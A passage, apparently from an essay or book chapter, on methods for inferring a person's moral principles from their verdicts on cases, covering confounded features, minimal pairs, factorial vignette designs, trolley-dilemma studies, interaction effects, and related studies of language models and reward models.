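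The order of cases can have the same effect. The philosophers who became more or less likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect had read the same dilemmas in different orders. Greene et al. presented their dilemmas in random order, so order effects should roughly cancel out across a group. But randomizing doesn't help find one person's principles, because she reads the cases in only one order. If the first ten were gruesome, they may have made her more lenient towards the petty thief in the eleventh. A language model that reads each case separately cannot detect this.

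Factors outside the cases can also influence verdicts. Greene cites an experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno in which participants who had been put in a good mood were more willing to approve of a sacrifice. A researcher who collects verdicts in two sessions could check for such effects by repeating a few cases from the first session in the second.

### An audit of emotion descriptions

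Testing whether surface features alone predict people's choices can expose a weak set of cases, but the result is easy to overinterpret. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven computer systems wrote the descriptions. Other models try to predict which description a person chose, and a high score is supposed to show that a model understands the video.

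Using 1,625 pairs from the newer version of the dataset, Yang and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on only the length of each description and which system wrote it. It scored 65.8, where guessing scores about 50. Large language models that read the descriptions, and in some cases also received the video and sound, scored about 67 after training on the same task.

People preferred the least popular system's descriptions 32% of the time and the most popular system's 79% of the time. Always picking the description from the system with the better record matches people's choices in 66% of the pairs. The trained models were not told which system wrote each description, but they could have inferred it from the style, since a basic word-counting program identified the system 99.5% of the time. In the 552 pairs where people preferred the description from the system with the worse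 record, the trained models still chose the other description 63% to 80% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then tested their predictor by changing its inputs. When they randomly shuffled the system names, the score of the version that used only names fell from 65.5 to 47.3. In the version that used names and lengths, swapping the two names in each pair reversed 45% of choices, while swapping the lengths reversed 32%. These results are good evidence about what controls the predictor.

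Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence that the people who watched the videos cared about style. Suppose system A describes the emotions better than system B in 66 of every 100 videos, and an annotator watches each video closely and always picks the better description. "Choose A" will match 66 of her choices, even though she never considered which system wrote which description. If the annotator were less attentive, some of the 34 choices of B could be careless. Each pair in the newer dataset has only one annotator, so the choices can't be checked against anyone else's.

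Likewise, how well the presence of a phone predicts Mira's verdicts depends on the stories she was given as well as on how she judged them. Since a phone predicts 90% of her verdicts, a score of 90% is no evidence that a method has found her reason. It would be equally wrong to conclude that her talk of betrayal hides a dislike of phones.

### Checking the cases before inducing anything

The simplest check is to list the features that might matter, including uninteresting ones such as length and the victim's sex, and count how often each pair occurs together. Ana's twelve cases leave two cells empty, so no method could separate the effects of the two features. All of Mira's cells contain stories, but the correlation between phones and betrayals is (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / (50 × 50) = 0.8. In a linear equation like Hoffman's, a correlation *r* between two features multiplies the variance of their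 estimated weights by 1 / (1 − *r*²). For Mira this is about 2.8, so a researcher would need nearly three times as many stories to estimate either weight as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

The remedy is to write more stories with the combinations of features that few stories have. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations. Assigning features to stories at random takes fewer stories and keeps the correlations small on average. But it can produce odd stories, and some features can't be separated. For example, it is hard to write a story in which someone betrays a secret without telling anybody anything.

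Item-level analysis shows which cases a result depends on. McGuire and colleagues did this without new participants, by examining each dilemma separately instead of averaging across each set. To check an induced principle this way, a researcher can list the cases that raise its score and remove a few to see whether it still outperforms competing principles. If "harming someone up close is wrong" does so only when the architect dilemma and similar cases are included, its score reflects how people judge those particular cases. Baron (2015) analyzed response times more formally, across 24 studies. His model allows both people and dilemmas to differ, and tests whether approving is slower than disapproving when a given person is about equally likely to do either on a given dilemma. This prevents easy cases with unanimous answers from being mistaken for evidence about hard ones.

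The third check, which Yang and colleagues used, is to train a simple program to predict the verdicts from surface features before inducing any principles. These features include word counts, length, the order of presentation and the name of whoever wrote the case. The researcher should test the program on cases left out of its training. Its score is a better baseline for the induced principles than chance. With Mira's stories the baseline would be about 90%, so a list of principles that scored 91% would improve on it by only about one percentage point.

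The cases that the program gets wrong are then the most useful ones. A program that relies on phones gets ten of Mira's verdicts wrong, on the five betrayals in person and the five innocent phone calls. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for these verdicts. If she did object to phones and slipped ten times at random, the slips should be scattered over all 100 stories, and the chance that they would land on exactly these ten is about one in 17 trillion. An objection to betrayal explains the verdicts without any slips. But an objection to anything else that the author put into all 50 betrayals and none of the other stories would also explain them, and these checks can find such a feature only if somebody thinks to look for it.

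## Testing a principle by changing one feature of a case

Finding out which of two linked features a person responds to requires new cases. The simplest design is a minimal pair, two cases that differ in only one feature. If a person condemns the agent in one case and excuses them in the other, the feature that differs is the obvious explanation.

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), the American philosopher James Rachels used a well-known pair of cases to attack the view that killing is worse than letting die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones would also gain from his young cousin's death and enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels expected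 readers to think Jones no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

Rachels's argument depends on giving both men the same motive, plan and result, so that the cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die. Most killings that people hear about are murders, while the best-known cases of letting die involve doctors who act out of kindness. Killing may therefore seem worse because of the motives that usually go with it.

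A single pair of cases tests one difference against one background, and Rachels supplied the verdicts himself. Psychologists and sociologists use a larger design, the factorial vignette experiment. The researcher picks several features, writes stories for every combination of them or for a random selection, and asks people to judge the stories. Because the features are uncorrelated except by chance, the researcher can estimate the effect of each one separately.

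### Ana's forty cases

Suppose a researcher fills the two empty cells of Ana's table by writing forty new stories, ten for each combination of promise and distress, and randomly assigns the features to the stories. Ana condemns the agent in 21 of the stories.

| | Victim in distress | No distress |
|---|---|---|
| Promise broken | 9 of 10 condemned | 8 of 10 condemned |
| No promise broken | 3 of 10 condemned | 1 of 10 condemned |

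The *average effect* of a feature is the change in the share of condemned agents when the feature goes from absent to present, averaged over the combinations of the other features. Where the victim was in distress, Ana condemned 90% of the agents who broke a promise and 30% of the others. Where nobody was in distress, the figures were 80% and 10%. The average effect of a broken promise is therefore

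½ [(0.9 − 0.3) + (0.8 − 0.1)] = ½ (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.65.

The average effect of distress comes from comparing across the rows of the table instead:

½ [(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.3 − 0.1)] = ½ (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15.

Both candidate principles matched all twelve of her earlier verdicts. On the forty new stories, "breaking promises is wrong" matches 17 condemnations and 16 acquittals, or 82.5% of her verdicts, while "causing distress is wrong" matches 12 condemnations and 11 acquittals, or 57.5%. When every combination of features appears equally often, the share of verdicts that a one-feature principle matches is always ½ plus half the feature's average effect on how often she condemns, so a principle about a feature with no effect matches half. The combined rules do worse than the promise principle alone. Condemning anyone who broke a promise or caused distress matches 72.5% of her verdicts, and condemning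 only those who did both matches 67.5%.

If we treat the forty stories as a small sample of those Ana might have read, the margin of error for each effect is about 0.23 in either direction. The effect of a broken promise is clearly above zero, between about 0.4 and 0.9. The effect of distress could be zero or as high as 0.4. To halve the margin, Ana would have to judge about 160 stories.

So the promise is very probably an operative factor for Ana, and distress may be a weak one. If she judged the first twelve stories the same way, she condemned those six agents mainly because of the promises, or because of something that still came with the promises in the new stories, such as the word "promised". The arithmetic doesn't show whether she held the broken promises against the agents.

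The researcher could also have written ten stories in four versions each. Forty separate stories differ in their characters, settings and stakes, which adds noise. Using four versions of the same story would remove that noise, but Ana would soon recognize the brother at the bus stop and might work out what the researcher was testing. Researchers who study groups can avoid this by showing each participant only one version. With a single person, they could spread the versions over several weeks and hide them among unrelated stories.

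### Why pushing a man seems worse than pulling a lever

In 2001, Greene and his co-workers had to guess why pushing a man off a footbridge seems worse than diverting a trolley onto a side track. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested several possible answers by varying them separately, including a new one, *personal force*. An agent uses personal force when his own muscles produce the force that hits the victim, as when he pushes someone with his hands or a stick. Shooting someone doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does dropping a weight on someone by releasing a lever.

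In four versions of the footbridge dilemma, a bystander called Joe can save five railway workers by making a man with a heavy backpack fall in front of the trolley.

| What Joe does | Stands close to the man | Touches him | Uses personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | yes | yes | yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | yes | no | yes |
| Opens a trap door with a switch beside him | yes | no | no |
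| Opens the trap door from a distance | no | no | no |

Each row differs from the next in one column, so the table contains three minimal pairs. Greene and colleagues recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, showed each person one version, and asked them to rate how acceptable Joe's act would be on a nine-point scale. They found no reliable difference between opening the trap door from nearby and from a distance, or between pushing the man by hand and with a pole. But people rated pushing him with the pole about 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than opening the trap door from beside him.

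The four groups had between 72 and 160 members and add up to 468 people, although the paper gives a total of 620. The groups in the hands-and-pole comparison were small enough that the experiment would miss a difference below about 0.3 standard deviations more often than not, so touching could still have a small effect.

In a second experiment, 91 people judged a case in which a speedboat can reach five drowning swimmers in time only if it loses a passenger who cannot swim. On a seven-point scale, where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him out with an oar and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbles off the back. Again, the use of force affected people's ratings but touch did not. However, accelerating differs from pushing with an oar in other ways too, since the agent acts on the boat and not directly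 on the passenger.

These results changed how Greene and colleagues interpreted an earlier study by Cushman, Young and Hauser, who had written controlled pairs of cases and found that physical contact made harm seem worse. Only two of that study's nineteen dilemmas about harmful acts included contact without personal force or personal force without contact, so an effect of force would have looked like an effect of contact.

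The remaining candidate was intention. The doctrine of double effect rests on this distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Greene and colleagues wrote four more dilemmas, covering every combination of intention and personal force, and gave each to a separate group. In two of them, Joe diverts the trolley onto a loop that leads back towards the five workers, and either a man on the loop or a heavy weight behind him stops it before it reaches them. In the other two, a man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch, and Joe either knocks him off while running past or deliberately pushes him out of the way.

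Participants rated the deliberate push as less acceptable than each of the other three acts, which did not differ reliably from one another. Running into the man and knocking him to his death involves touching him, harming him directly and creating a new threat instead of deflecting an existing one. Researchers had proposed all three features as explanations of the footbridge dilemma, but here they made no detectable difference when the harm was unintended.

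Greene and colleagues then re-sorted the nineteen dilemmas from the earlier study by force and intention and compared their average ratings on the same seven-point scale.

| | The harm is a means | The harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| No personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

The average effect of force is only ½ [(2.92 − 3.58) + (4.53 − 4.25)] = −0.19 points. But force lowers the rating by 0.66 points when the harm is a means and has no reliable effect when the harm is a side effect. A researcher who looked only at the average would probably dismiss force, because an average conceals how a feature's effect can depend on the others present.

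The two experiments on intention gave different results on whether it matters without personal force. In the loop dilemmas it made no detectable difference, while in the nineteen older dilemmas it lowered the rating by 0.67. The loop comparison had 152 people in one group and 74 in the other, too few to rule out a small effect. The reported result for the overall effect of force in that experiment is also unclear, because the printed test statistic would normally count as significant but the printed probability would not.

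Greene and colleagues replaced the rough 2001 category of "personal" harm with a combination of two features, harming someone as a means and doing it with one's own muscles. They expect others to refine it, and they list open questions, such as whether throwing counts as pushing. The line between means and side effects is also uncertain. For example, Joe needs to push the man out of his way, but he doesn't need the man to be harmed.

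A model might induce "it is wrong to use your own muscles to sacrifice someone" from people's verdicts. This principle would pass tests that "it is wrong to touch someone you sacrifice" fails. But few people would say that Joe's use of his muscles is what they hold against him. Greene and colleagues ask whether philosophers who defend the doctrine of double effect because it seems intuitive would also accept a doctrine of personal force. A factor may therefore influence people's verdicts even if they would be embarrassed to learn that it does.

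### Pairs that differ in more than they seem to

Earlier experiments, including one by Marc Hauser and colleagues, had found that people disapprove more in the loop dilemma when the man's body stops the trolley than when a heavy object does. Greene and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording. In the first version, participants read that there was a heavy object on the side track and that the object was a man. In the second, they read that a man was standing in front of a heavy object. Only the first version described a person as an object, so participants may have reacted to that instead of to Joe's intention.

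Readers can form different beliefs even from identical wording. Someone told that a man's body would stop a trolley may doubt it and judge Joe for taking a pointless risk. Greene and colleagues asked participants to set such doubts aside and excluded those who said they could not. They then asked the rest how likely the outcome was to be as described, worse or better, and adjusted the results for their answers. People who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings. Their doubts may have influenced their verdicts, or they may have disliked the act first and then found a reason to doubt that it would work.

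Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, tried to reduce such accidents by revising 46 existing dilemmas. They varied four features: personal force, intention, who benefits from the sacrifice, and whether the victim's death was avoidable. They also adjusted the length, style and question format. All four features, and combinations of them, affected participants' judgments.

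Repeating an experiment many times doesn't reduce the number of features that differ between its two cases. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, Bago and colleagues found that people in all 45 countries they studied were more willing to sacrifice someone by using the switch than by pushing him off the footbridge. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three sacrificial dilemmas and found the same general pattern everywhere, though stronger in some countries. Studies on this scale are excellent evidence that the verdicts differ, but to learn which feature causes the difference, researchers still need to vary the features one at a time.

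Comparing two cases that differ in only one feature can also leave open how that feature affects people's verdicts. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* gives the example of a driver who can avoid a worse accident by swerving either into an old lady or into a scaffold that collapses and kills her. If people find the scaffold version more acceptable, they may object less strongly to the harm, care more about the lives saved, or both. Any of these could produce the same difference in verdicts.

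### Pairs written by language models

Writing good pairs by hand is slow, so researchers now use language models, which can produce hundreds in an afternoon. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, began with dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good cause, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write up to three new versions of each. One made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one made the victims people close to the agent. They instructed the model to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes the same, and then reviewed the results by hand. The final set had 302 dilemmas and 585 variations.

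They tested 22 language models on these dilemmas and 132 people on 20 of them, with each person seeing only one version of any dilemma. People were 12.2 percentage points more willing to break the rule when the victims were close to the agent, 10.5 points more willing when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 points more willing when the benefits were explicit. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

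The main danger is that a rewrite changes more than the target feature. When "hostages" becomes "your family", the agent has closer ties to the victims but also much more to lose, and may have special duties towards them. A description of terrified screams adds emotion, but it also adds suffering, which would matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the shift could come from adding almost any sentence to the story.

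Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used David Reber and colleagues' remedy of rewriting twice. They studied whether features such as jargon or flattery sway models that choose between chatbot answers. A language model first rewrote an answer to add, say, flattery, then rewrote the new answer to remove it. The researchers discarded the original and compared the two rewritten answers.

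Suppose we do this with one of the stories in which Ana excused the agent. The model adds a broken promise but also makes the prose more dramatic. If the promise makes Ana 60 points more likely to condemn the agent and the drama makes her 10 points more likely, comparing this version with the original gives an effect of 70 points. If the model then removes the promise but keeps the dramatic prose, comparing the two rewritten stories gives the correct effect of 60 points. This works only for unintended changes that the model makes both when it adds the promise and when it removes it. If it makes the agent ruder when adding a promise and politer when removing one, the two rewritten stories will differ in the agent's manners as well as in the promise.

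People also judged the rewritten answers in this study, 100 pairs for each feature. They preferred the more flattering answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges preferred it 75% to 85% of the time. In ordinary data, people had chosen an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. The correlation between jargon and people's choices was lower in the rewritten pairs. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany something people value, such as expertise, and the rewriting may have separated the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more easily when it is the main difference between two answers. The study measured preferences between chatbot answers, not moral verdicts, but changing one feature of a moral case could draw attention to that feature in the same way.

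Researchers can also check each rewrite before they use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, rely on surface features. The word "never", for instance, is much more common in pairs of sentences that contradict each other, but this does not show that a given classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava expressed each suspected feature as a short piece of code, so that a program could confirm that an edit had removed it. A second language model checked that the edit preserved the meaning relevant to the task, and rejected edits were redone. Of ten features associated with the categories in the training data, removal tests confirmed that one classifier relied on nine and another, trained on the same data, relied on only six.

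A program can check whether a story contains the word "promised" but not whether a character breaks a promise, so checking for most features in moral principles would require a reader or another language model.

### Adding and removing the supposed reason

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of reward models by rewriting the answers they score. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during its training. Given two answers, an explanation names a feature, such as a concrete example, that supposedly earned one of them the higher score. A language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it.

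Testing in both directions catches some bad rewrites. A rewrite that improves every answer would pass the adding test but fail the removing test, and one that worsens every answer would do the reverse. If rewrites moved the scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests.

GPT-4o's explanations predicted 75% to 79% of the three reward models' preferences, but only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. This is the gap between fitting verdicts and identifying their causes, measured on systems whose scores the researchers could check as often as they liked. Some of the failures may be due to clumsy rewrites rather than wrong explanations. He and colleagues then used the test results to train other models to explain the scores. These models' explanations predicted 82% to 92% of preferences and passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time.

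Ordinary data can sometimes give nearly the same answer as minimal pairs. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented cities. For each kind of item, a model made 20,000 choices, with 50 differently worded questions and both orders of presentation. The researchers fitted an equation that weighted each feature, such as being a prime number or starting with a vowel. They then built minimal pairs, in which one feature varied and the others on their list stayed as constant as possible. The equation's predictions correlated 0.94 with the minimal-pair results for numbers and 0.88 for names.

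Simple counts would have been misleading. Multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of their comparisons in the ordinary data, so the models seemed to be indifferent to them or to avoid them. In the minimal pairs, however, being a multiple of ten raised a number's chance of winning 31 to 35 percentage points above one half. This preference presumably didn't show in the counts because the models also tended to favour primes and high digit sums, and a multiple of ten is never prime and ends in a zero, which lowers its digit sum. The equation could separate these influences because each feature sometimes occurred without the others, whereas promises and distress never occurred separately in Ana's first twelve stories.

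The two methods agreed, but both used the same list of features, so a missing feature could have distorted both in the same way. The wording of the question also mattered. When Blumer and colleagues asked which number the model "would put first", it almost always gave the one that comes first on the number line.

The results on classifiers, reward models and choices between names come from tests of models, not people. Models are much easier to test. If Ana took thirty seconds over each choice, 20,000 choices would take her about 167 hours, and she would remember many of the earlier ones. A researcher can give a model each pair in a fresh conversation, so earlier questions cannot influence its answer or reveal the purpose of the test.

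### Principles induced from human moral verdicts

Existing experiments on people cover parts of the procedure. Sauter and Schirmer used a language model to write minimal changes to moral dilemmas and tested how these affected people's judgments, but they took the features from moral psychology instead of inducing them from the participants' own verdicts. Their comparison of people with language models is still relevant to induction. One model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, yet the shifts in its judgments when benefits were made explicit or suffering vivid correlated with people's shifts at 0.52 and 0.61. Another model agreed on 65%, but its correlations were 0.40 and 0.50. These figures are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that a model can agree with people's verdicts more often while responding less like them to changes in a case.

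Agrawal and colleagues came closer by using new experiments to confirm three effects they had first found in the Moral Machine decisions. But they wrote the descriptions of those effects themselves, and the results are for large groups, not individual participants.

A researcher could apply the whole procedure to Ana. A language model would induce several principles from her existing verdicts, and the researcher would choose the four that fit best, even if some seem silly. Four features have sixteen combinations, so three stories for each would make 48. In a factorial design, every story contributes to the estimate of every feature's effect, so the 48 stories would measure four average effects about as precisely as the forty stories measured two.

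## What single-feature changes cannot show

Suppose Ana judges the 48 stories and one of the four features has no effect on her verdicts. Crossing the matching principle off the list would assume that a feature that matters to a person in one case matters wherever it appears. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued against this assumption, as it appears in moral arguments, in *The additive fallacy* (1988).

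Kagan's best-known target is Rachels's pair of drowned cousins. Readers tend to find Jones, who lets his cousin die, no better than Smith, who drowns his. Kagan pointed out that equally careful pairs can give the opposite result, and *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes one. A mountain rescue worker is driving two injured people to hospital when she sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If she stops to free him, the other two will die, so she drives on. In the second version, the boulder blocks the road, and she can reach the hospital only by pushing it towards Charlie, which will kill him. It seems permissible to drive on but not to push the boulder. This pair is as good a reason to think the difference between killing and letting die is relevant as the cousins are to think it isn't.

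Kagan traced the problem to the assumption that the moral status of an act is a sum, to which each feature contributes a separate amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* repeats his question of why it should be a sum and not, say, a product. Suppose Ana's blame equals the harm a person did multiplied by how clearly they foresaw it. Changing only the foresight in a story where nobody gets hurt would then not change her verdict, even though foresight is one of the two things she bases her blame on.

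Kagan's objection is about what matters morally, but it also applies when the researcher asks what matters to Ana. She may condemn Smith and Jones equally and still condemn only the rescue worker who pushes the boulder. Hill argues in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that when some pairs make killing seem worse and others don't, at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. That may be right about morality, but the researcher still has to explain what led Ana to each verdict, including any mistaken one.

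The drowned cousins may also be a bad case for finding a difference between killing and letting die. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued that killing is harder to justify than letting die, which doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse. Smith and Jones both want a child dead for money, so neither has any justification to weigh. Richard Trammell, another philosopher, remarked that two wines can taste different even if you can't tell them apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice. Before dropping a principle, the researcher should check whether Ana condemned the agent in every version of the stories. If she did, the feature had no room to change her verdict, and the researcher needs stories in which her verdict could go either way.

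### Reasons and the conditions they need

Dancy thinks that reasons are facts about the situation, and that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. Philosophers call the second view holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. That a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, this may defeat the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all. An audience that will appreciate the joke enables the humour to be a reason, but is not itself the reason. An unduly sombre mood can make the reason stronger.

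A minimal pair shows only that changing one feature changed the verdict. Suppose Ana condemns people who break promises they gave freely, excuses people who break promises they were pressured into, and doesn't condemn anyone who made no promise. Starting from an agent she condemns, a researcher can reverse her verdict by removing the promise or by adding the pressure. On this test, the absence of pressure matters as much as the broken promise. But Ana doesn't hold the absence of pressure against the agent, although it allows the broken promise to count against them.

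Testing every combination of the two conditions can't show which one is Ana's reason and which one enables it, because she condemns only when both hold. Several philosophers would abolish the distinction and say that her reason is the whole fact that he broke a promise he had freely given. Dancy rejects this, and one worry is that reasons that include so much would seldom recur from case to case. For principle induction, the larger reason is usually good enough. "Breaking a freely given promise is wrong" predicts Ana's verdicts, and she would probably recognise it as her view. Holism, the view that reasons depend on context, doesn't rule out such principles. On one reading, Kant thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law, so a strict believer in principles can accept holism.

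Ratings can also help show whether something defeats a reason or only outweighs it. Suppose Ana rates acts from 1 to 7. If the pressure on someone to make a promise only outweighs the reason to keep it, Ana should still rate breaking the promise a little worse than doing the same thing without having promised. If the pressure defeats that reason, she should rate the two acts the same.

### What it costs to test combinations

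The best general reply to Kagan and Dancy is to vary several features together and estimate their interactions, meaning how much the effect of one depends on another. Greene and colleagues had to do this to find that personal force matters when the harm is a means but not when it is a side effect.

In Ana's forty stories, distress raised the share of agents she condemned by 0.1 among those who broke a promise and by 0.2 among the rest. The interaction is the difference, −0.1, with a margin of error of about ±0.46. That is twice the margin for an average effect, because the interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only half of the stories. So distress could matter much more to Ana when a promise is broken, or much less.

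Ana would have to judge 160 stories to measure the interaction as precisely as the forty stories measured the average effects. A three-way interaction, such as whether distress matters only when the agent broke a promise and had given it freely, would require four times as many, or 640. At half a minute each, those would take her more than five hours.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Four features form six pairs, and ten form 45. A researcher who tests all 45 pairs at the usual 5% false-positive rate should expect to find about two interactions that don't exist. In practice, she has to choose a few that seem plausible and hope that the others are small.

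Ignoring interactions can be worse. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but the two together are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. In Keeling's stricter version, the runner should go if it is both hot and raining or neither, and otherwise stay at home. If somebody actually decides this way, a change in the heat always changes his decision. Yet the average effect of heat on his staying at home is

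½ [(1 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = 0,

and so is the average effect of rain. A researcher who looked only at average effects would conclude that he doesn't care about the weather.

No set of weights can describe him either. Suppose he stays at home exactly when the weights of heat, *h*, and rain, *r*, add up to more than some threshold *t*. He runs when it is neither hot nor raining, so *t* is at least zero. He stays at home when only one of them is present, so *h* and *r* are each greater than *t*. Then *h* + *r* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so he would also stay at home on hot, wet days, when in fact he runs.

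Keeling doesn't think such examples refute the idea that reasons add up, because its defenders can reply that the examples misidentify the reason. The runner's real reason may be how unpleasant the run would be, with heat and rain mattering only because they affect that. Similarly, if two features interact strangely in the verdicts used to induce a principle, the person judging may be responding to a third feature that depends on both.

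### Two reasons where one would do

Omar condemned a club treasurer who stole from the till and let a junior colleague take the blame. To test his reasons, a researcher writes three more versions of the story, removing the theft, the blame-shifting, or both.

| | A junior colleague takes the blame | Nobody else takes the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer stole the money | condemned | condemned |
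| The treasurer lost the money by accident | condemned | excused |

The original story is in the top left cell. Omar still condemns the treasurer if the researcher removes only the theft or only the colleague. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each reason is enough without the other. A test that removes one feature at a time therefore misses both reasons.

Tests should add features as well as remove them. Adding either feature to the innocent accident in the bottom right cell is enough to make Omar condemn the treasurer, and each feature has an average effect of 0.5 over the whole table. However, it would be a mistake to require an explanation to succeed both when a feature is added and when it is removed. He et al. required this of explanations for reward models' scores, and a similar rule for verdicts would reject "stealing is wrong" in Omar's case.

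The full table still doesn't show whether both things affected Omar's verdict on the original story or only one did, since both possibilities fit the same four verdicts. A finer scale may help here too. If Omar rates the treasurer who did both things worse than either treasurer who did only one, both probably counted. Equal ratings would be harder to interpret, since Omar might already have given the thief the worst rating available.

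### Causes that are only wording

Suppose one story says that a hospital director with too little medicine treated sixty of her hundred patients, and another says that she left forty of the hundred untreated. Ana excuses the director in the first story and condemns her in the second. The test correctly identifies the wording as what changed Ana's verdict, but Ana would hardly consider the wording a reason to condemn the director.

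The second wording may have affected Ana by reminding her of a reason she already had, that nobody should abandon the sick. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) found that people's judgments depended on how far they agreed with rules against harm and on whether the dilemma drew attention to the rules or to the consequences. A minimal pair can't show whether Ana responded to her belief about abandoning the sick or only to the sound of "untreated".

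The natural remedy is to show Ana both stories and ask her whether the difference should count. If she says it shouldn't and then gives both directors the same verdict, the wording had affected her judgment, but she rejects it as a reason. However, her answer reflects what she thinks after comparing the stories, and she may have thought differently before.

### When each person sees one version

When each participant sees only one version, as in many of the experiments on personal force, researchers can't compare a person's verdicts on the two versions.

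Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups isn't enough to measure the size of wording and order effects. Suppose 60% of one group condemn an act and 40% of another group condemn the same act described in different words. If the groups are alike, at least 20% of people must be sensitive to the wording. But the figure could be as high as 100%, if 60% of people would condemn the act only in the first wording and the other 40% only in the second.

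Opposite reasons can even cancel out completely. Suppose a hundred people judge a woman who sees a theft and doesn't report it. In one version the thief is a stranger, and in the other he is her brother.

| How they judge her silence | People | Condemn if stranger | Condemn if brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to a brother excuses it | 30 | yes | no |
| Shielding a brother is favouritism | 30 | no | yes |
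| She should always report a theft | 20 | yes | yes |
| It is none of her business | 20 | no | no |

Fifty of the hundred people condemn her in each version, so the average effect of kinship is zero, even though kinship decides the verdict for sixty of them. The pooled verdicts would therefore give a model no basis for inducing a principle about brothers.

A nonzero average effect can be just as misleading about individuals, because a weak effect in everyone can produce the same average as a strong effect in a few people. Cheng and Novick (1992) cite a similar difficulty in research on how people judge causes, where Shaklee and Tucker found that their participants used such different rules that "characterization of group judgment by any single rule would be inappropriate".

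### When each person sees both

If each participant judges both versions, researchers can immediately identify the sixty people whose verdicts depend on the brother. But the first version may change how participants judge the second, especially when the two are side by side.

Barak Corren et al. (2016) tested this with two dilemmas of the kind that people usually judge differently. The difference is often explained by whether the harm is intended or incidental. When people considered the two dilemmas together, they dropped that distinction. Some favoured acting in both, since it saves more lives, and others rejected acting in both. A researcher would therefore find that intention matters to people if the cases were shown separately, but not if they were shown only side by side. Barak Corren et al. also warn that comparing cases may polarize people. An average would poorly summarize a group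 that has split in this way.

Comparison can also make a feature matter more. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) compared joint with separate evaluation of six pairs of sacrificial dilemmas, in six studies with 719 participants. People who judged the cases separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. People who saw the two cases together thought the indirect killing was worse. Presumably the number of lives saved is hard to weigh without a comparison, whereas a direct killing looks bad on its own.

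It isn't obvious which answers are closer to a person's actual reasons. Ana gave her original twelve verdicts one at a time, so a concern that appears only when she compares two stories probably didn't move her then. Someone who wants principles that Ana would stand by might still prefer the comparison, since it lets her notice that she has treated like cases differently, much as reflective equilibrium does. But if comparing the same two dilemmas leads different people to opposite principles, some of them may first adopt their principle while making the comparison.

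Even with forty different stories, Ana could have noticed by the fifteenth that many involved promises and started looking for them. The researcher can compare the effect of promises in the first twenty stories with their effect in the last twenty, but the margin of error on that difference is again about 0.46, so she could detect only a large change. With fifty participants who read the stories in different random orders, she could check whether promises matter as much in their first verdicts, which no earlier story can have influenced, as in their later ones.

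## Comparing verdicts with the justifications people give

Changing the cases can show that broken promises affect Ana's verdicts, but not whether she held the promises against the people who broke them. One way to find out is to ask her for her reasons. If she names the feature that changes her verdicts, the two kinds of evidence support each other. If she names another feature, or none, the researcher has to decide whether she left out one of her reasons or the feature affected her verdicts without her having it in mind.

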